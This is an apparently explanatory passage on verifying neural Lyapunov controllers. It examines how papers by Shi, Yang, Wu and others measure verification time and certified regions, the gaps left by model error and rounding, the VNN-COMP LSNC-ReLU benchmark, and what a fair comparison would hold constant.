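A guarantee is harder to extend to the real system when the model is fitted, because the model's error need not vanish near the equilibrium. The three-dimensional quadrotor model of Dai and colleagues has a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.01. In the toy system x' = 0.9x with V = |x|, an error of that size could cancel the decrease in V at every state within 0.1 of the equilibrium, so the proof would again show only that the state arrives near the equilibrium. A proof also needs a bound on the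 largest error, which a mean error does not provide.

Even exact equations leave out worn parts, sensor delays and other features of a physical machine. A second reviewer of the paper by Chang and colleagues asked for a test on real hardware. Chang and colleagues replied that they could add one with wheeled robots, but all the published experiments are simulations.

The last gap is in the verifier's arithmetic, because the underlying theory assumes exact real numbers but computers round. In single precision, a common format on graphics processors, rounding can change a number just above 1 by up to 6 × 10⁻⁸. Suppose V is 10⁻⁶ and is computed as the difference between two network outputs, both slightly above 1. A 10 per cent decrease in V is then 10⁻⁷, which rounding errors in the two outputs could cancel. Far from the equilibrium, V and its decrease are much larger, so rounding is unlikely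 to matter unless the proof has almost no margin.

One reason Chang and colleagues give for excluding the ball is numerical problems such as underflow, where a number becomes too small for the computer to represent. None of the papers by Chang et al., Wu et al., Yang et al., or Ledesma Martin and Pauli bounds the rounding errors in its proofs. A verifier can remove this gap by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which makes the bounds slightly looser. The machine's own computer also rounds when it evaluates the controller, so a complete proof would treat that error as a small disturbance of the command.

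## How do papers measure ease of verification?

Even sound proofs are hard to compare because papers measure the difficulty of verification differently. Most report the verifier's running time and the volume of the certified region, and either number alone can be misleading. Shi and colleagues report both for three sets of networks, on the pendulum with strong motors and on path tracking with the looser steering limit. The boxes for these two tasks have areas of 576 and 36, respectively.

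| Networks | Pendulum: time | Pendulum: area | Path tracking: time | Path tracking: area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 11.3 s | 53 | 11.7 s | 14.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 33 s | 239 | 39 s | 18.3 |
| Shi and colleagues, from the undivided region | 12.4 s | 505 | 19.2 s | 20.8 |

Verification time alone can be misleading because it doesn't account for the size of the certified region. Wu and colleagues' pendulum controller takes a third as long to verify as Yang and colleagues', but its certified region fills only 9 per cent of the box, compared with 41 per cent for Yang and colleagues'.

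Dividing area by time doesn't settle which is easier to verify. Yang and colleagues score higher on the pendulum, with 7.2 units of area per second against 4.7, while Wu and colleagues score higher on path tracking, with 1.2 against 0.5. The measure also includes the verifier's start-up time. According to Yang and colleagues, α,β-CROWN spent most of the 11.3 seconds starting up. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, measured its start-up at 6.0 seconds on tiny networks. If start-up also took 6 seconds here, the two pendulum proofs themselves took about 5 and 27 seconds, a ratio of 5. If it took 10 seconds, they took 1.3 and 23 seconds, a ratio of 18. Per unit of area, the larger region could therefore have been about as easy to verify as the smaller one, or four times harder.

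### What the measures leave out

Papers do not always make clear what a verification time includes. Shi and colleagues report 1.8 seconds for the pendulum when α,β-CROWN starts from the training boxes. That is less than a third of the program's start-up time in the competition, so either their machine started it much faster or the 1.8 seconds leave out part of the start-up.

It can also be unclear how many runs a reported time covers. Yang and colleagues find the threshold ρ by bisection but don't say whether the 8.9 hours for the lidar quadrotor cover the whole search or only one successful run.

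Counting the boxes that the verifier examines avoids both problems with the clock. Shi and colleagues give these counts:

| System | Boxes at the end of training | Proved without more splitting | Boxes examined by the verifier | Time from the training boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong | 68,686 | 99.9993% | 12 | 1.8 s |
| Pendulum, weak | 2.3 million | 99.91% | 14,196 | 2.2 s |
| Path tracking, strong | 596,100 | 98.4% | 60,079 | 3.0 s |
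| Path tracking, weak | 1.3 million | 99.6% | 78,144 | 3.6 s |
| PVTOL | 19 million | 95.6% | 41 million | 16 s |
| Quadrotor | 29 million | 95.6% | 154 million | 49 s |
| Quadrotor with lidar | 20 million | 94.0% | 2.7 billion | 0.8 h |

Weakening the pendulum's motors barely changes the time, but it raises the number of boxes from 12 to 14,196. The count of 12 cannot include the 68,686 boxes from training, so it seems to omit work already done during training.

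Some boxes also take longer to verify than others. The verifier processed about 3 million boxes per second for the quadrotor but only 1 million for the lidar version, whose closed loop also contains a network that estimates the state. A count of MILP cells isn't comparable to a count of boxes, because the solver may search a large tree of 0–1 choices inside a single cell.

Shi and colleagues monitor training by the share of boxes that pass without more splitting. This share is easy to compute, but it doesn't measure how hard the remaining boxes are. PVTOL and the quadrotor have the same share, yet the quadrotor's proof took almost four times as many boxes. On path tracking, the version with the higher share needed more boxes. Each box left unproved after training led to about 50 further boxes for PVTOL, 120 for the quadrotor and 2,200 for the lidar quadrotor.

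Including training time shows whether a method has only moved work from the verifier into training. For the pendulum with output feedback, Yang and colleagues' networks took 94 seconds to verify and 8.8 minutes in total, while Shi and colleagues' networks took 5 seconds to verify and 11.9 minutes in total.

Reported total times usually describe one successful run. Shi and colleagues trained their cart-pole controller in 49 minutes, but *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* reports that their method succeeded with only one of five seeds on that system. At that success rate, a designer would need five runs on average, or about four hours of training if failed runs take as long as successful ones.

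Five seeds also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. At the 95 per cent confidence level, one success in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5 to 72 per cent, and five successes in five with a true rate as low as 48 per cent.

Some papers, such as Ledesma Martin and Pauli's, count certification rounds, each consisting of training followed by a proof attempt. A method that trains for longer before each attempt may need fewer rounds without making any single proof shorter. Yang and colleagues run the verifier only after training, so their method would score well on this measure even when one proof takes most of a day.

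Papers usually estimate the volume of the certified region. Shi and colleagues, like Wu and colleagues, place a grid over the box, count the share of grid points inside the region and multiply by the volume of the box. A coarse grid can miss a thin region entirely. For example, the region x₁² + 100x₂² < 1 has an area of 0.31 in the square from −1 to 1. A grid with 11 evenly spaced points along each axis gives an estimate of 0.30, but one with 10 gives zero, because none of its points is close enough to the line x₂ = 0.

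The risk is greatest in high dimensions. Yang and colleagues' certified region for the lidar quadrotor fills about 7 millionths of its eight-dimensional box. A grid with five points per axis has 390,625 points, and only two or three of them would be expected to fall in the region. With ten points per axis, about 670 would. Shi and colleagues do not give their grid spacing, so readers cannot tell how precise the reported 164-fold increase is. V is quadratic for this system, so a standard formula gives the exact volume of the sublevel set if it lies inside the box.

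### An easier controller or a better verifier?

Verification can get faster because training produced a controller that is easier to verify or because the verifier improved. To measure the verifier's effect separately, Yang and colleagues timed α,β-CROWN and the original MILP verifier on networks produced by Wu and colleagues' code.

| System | State dimensions | α,β-CROWN | MILP | MILP time divided by α,β-CROWN time |
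|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s | 0.7 |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s | 1.1 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s | 3.5 |
| PVTOL | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s | 8.9 |

The networks within each row are the same, so training cannot explain the differences in time. Start-up time matters only on the small systems. Subtracting 10 seconds from α,β-CROWN's time would raise the cart-pole ratio from 3.5 to 3.8, but it would reverse the result on the pendulum.

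The test may still not separate the effect of the verifier from that of the condition it checks. Yang and colleagues timed their own verification procedure, which requires the Lyapunov function to decrease only where its value is below the threshold ρ, while Wu and colleagues' procedure requires it to decrease over almost the whole box. α,β-CROWN also runs faster with a graphics card, so the ratios partly reflect hardware.

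For PVTOL, both verifiers worked on the incomplete region left by the coding error in Wu and colleagues' program. This region consists of 64 separate boxes, one for each combination of positive and negative coordinates. Yang and colleagues kept it to make the times comparable, so the ratio of 8.9 is a valid comparison of speed there. Neither time is a good guide to how long the full box would take to verify, because the full box includes many states closer to the equilibrium.

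Verifiers also improve between papers. The developers of α,β-CROWN told Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique can cut the running time for neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. It removes the parts of a box where the verifier has already ruled out a violation, then computes tighter bounds for the rest. A group that adopted this update could therefore report a twofold speedup without changing how it trains.

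Part of the speedup that Shi and colleagues report over Yang and colleagues could come from a faster machine or a newer version of α,β-CROWN. Both papers list the same verification times for five of the older controllers, from 33 seconds to 8.9 hours, so Shi and colleagues probably copied those times instead of running the verifier again, although they did rerun the older training code. Neither paper names the graphics card.

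### The LSNC-ReLU benchmark

The annual neural network verification competition removes several of these uncertainties. The organisers run every program themselves on cloud machines of equal cost and adjust the time limits to account for each program's start-up time. Since 2025, the competition has included LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark for Lyapunov-stable neural control.

One version of the planar quadrotor benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a ReLU network. The α,β-CROWN team trained the controller and Lyapunov function V with CT-BaB, and the complete model has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each instance requires a proof on one random ring between two values of V. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the 2026 benchmark had 80 rings for one model and a total time limit of 0.6 hours, or about 27 seconds per ring.

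The number of programs entered for LSNC-ReLU rose from two of seven in 2025 (α,β-CROWN and PyRAT) to eight of thirteen in 2026 (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT, NeuralSAT, NNV, n2v, SuperSimple and Agate). α,β-CROWN won the main ranking in both years, but that ranking is a poor guide to performance on Lyapunov conditions. It excluded LSNC-ReLU in 2025, when that benchmark was in a separate track, and in 2026 it combined 24 benchmarks on subjects as different as image recognition and power grids.

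A verification program earns 10 points for any correct answer within the time limit, regardless of speed, and loses 150 for a wrong one. Finding a counterexample counts as much as finding a proof, so the number of solved instances may be a poor measure of how easy proofs are. In a 2025 benchmark of image classifiers, α,β-CROWN solved 153 of 180 instances, but Kaulen and colleagues list only 22 of those as proofs.

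LSNC-ReLU gives every verifier the same trained networks, so its results can be used to compare verifiers. They cannot show whether CT-BaB made the proofs easier, because LSNC-ReLU contains no quadrotor controller trained another way. The networks may also favour α,β-CROWN, because CT-BaB trains on the same kind of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN computes.

The benchmark of image classifiers comes closer to testing how training affects verification. It uses one architecture, three image datasets and three training methods, two of which are meant to make verification easier. Running one verifier on all nine networks and reporting results by training method would show how much those two methods help.

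A Lyapunov version would need different instances from those in LSNC-ReLU, where the rings depend on the values of V. With such rings, a new V would change the states to be checked as well as the networks. Regions with fixed limits on position, angle and speed would avoid this.

Another benchmark in the competition uses ReluSplitter, a program that makes some of an existing network's settled ReLUs undecided without changing the network's output. The modified networks are harder to verify, like the toy controller with large cancelling weights, so a test of a training method has to compare the networks themselves and not just their behaviour.

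SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program, could be a useful reference point for such a test. It runs a PGD search, then tries bound propagation without splitting. It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the main track in 2026. If certified training produced controllers that SuperSimple could verify on many more regions of equal size, the gain could not come from a more sophisticated search.

### What a fair comparison would hold constant

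Comparisons of ease of verification have to use the same machine, with the same motor limits and time step. Shi and colleagues use steps of 0.05 seconds for most systems but 0.01 seconds for the quadrotors and the output-feedback pendulum. A shorter step usually means that V decreases less per step, which leaves less margin for the verifier's errors. In the toy system, reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.02 raises the number of cells needed for interval arithmetic from 25 to 117 with the same controller.

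The required decrease κ matters for the same reason, but neither Yang and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues state in their papers which κ they used in their experiments.

Comparisons should also use the same box, and papers do not always make clear which one they used. For the pendulum with output feedback, Shi and colleagues credit Yang and colleagues with a certified region of volume 6.26. That region cannot fit inside the box in Yang and colleagues' main experiment, which has a volume of 2.49, but it would fit in the box that Shi and colleagues list, which has a volume of 23.4. The 94 seconds listed beside the certified volume may therefore belong to a different box or even a different controller.

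Differences between boxes also distort comparisons of certified regions. In Yang and colleagues' pendulum comparison, Chang and colleagues' method worked on a disc with an area of 113, and Zhou and colleagues' 2022 method worked on one with an area of 50. Both discs are too small to hold a region with an area of 239, the figure in the table above.

Researchers should compare verification times using the same verifier version, settings and hardware, and should time start-up separately. To separate the effects of training and the verifier, they could run an old and a new verifier on both old and new networks. Comparing the networks under one verifier shows the effect of training, and comparing the verifiers on one set of networks shows the effect of the verifier. If the new networks are faster to verify only with the new verifier, the gain depends on using both together.

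Each training method also needs several random seeds, and the average should include failed runs and the time they took. If the average included only controllers that pass, a method could look fast by failing on every difficult seed.

Matching the certified region is harder because each method produces a region of a different size and shape. One solution is to choose a set of starting states in advance and require every certificate to cover it. Another is to verify each controller at several thresholds and plot verification time against certified volume. Yang and colleagues' bisection already checks several thresholds, so recording the time of each check would provide part of this curve without extra computation. For the pendulum, such curves would show how long their controller takes to verify when its region is also reduced to an area of 53, which the published times of 11.3 and 33 seconds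 don't show.
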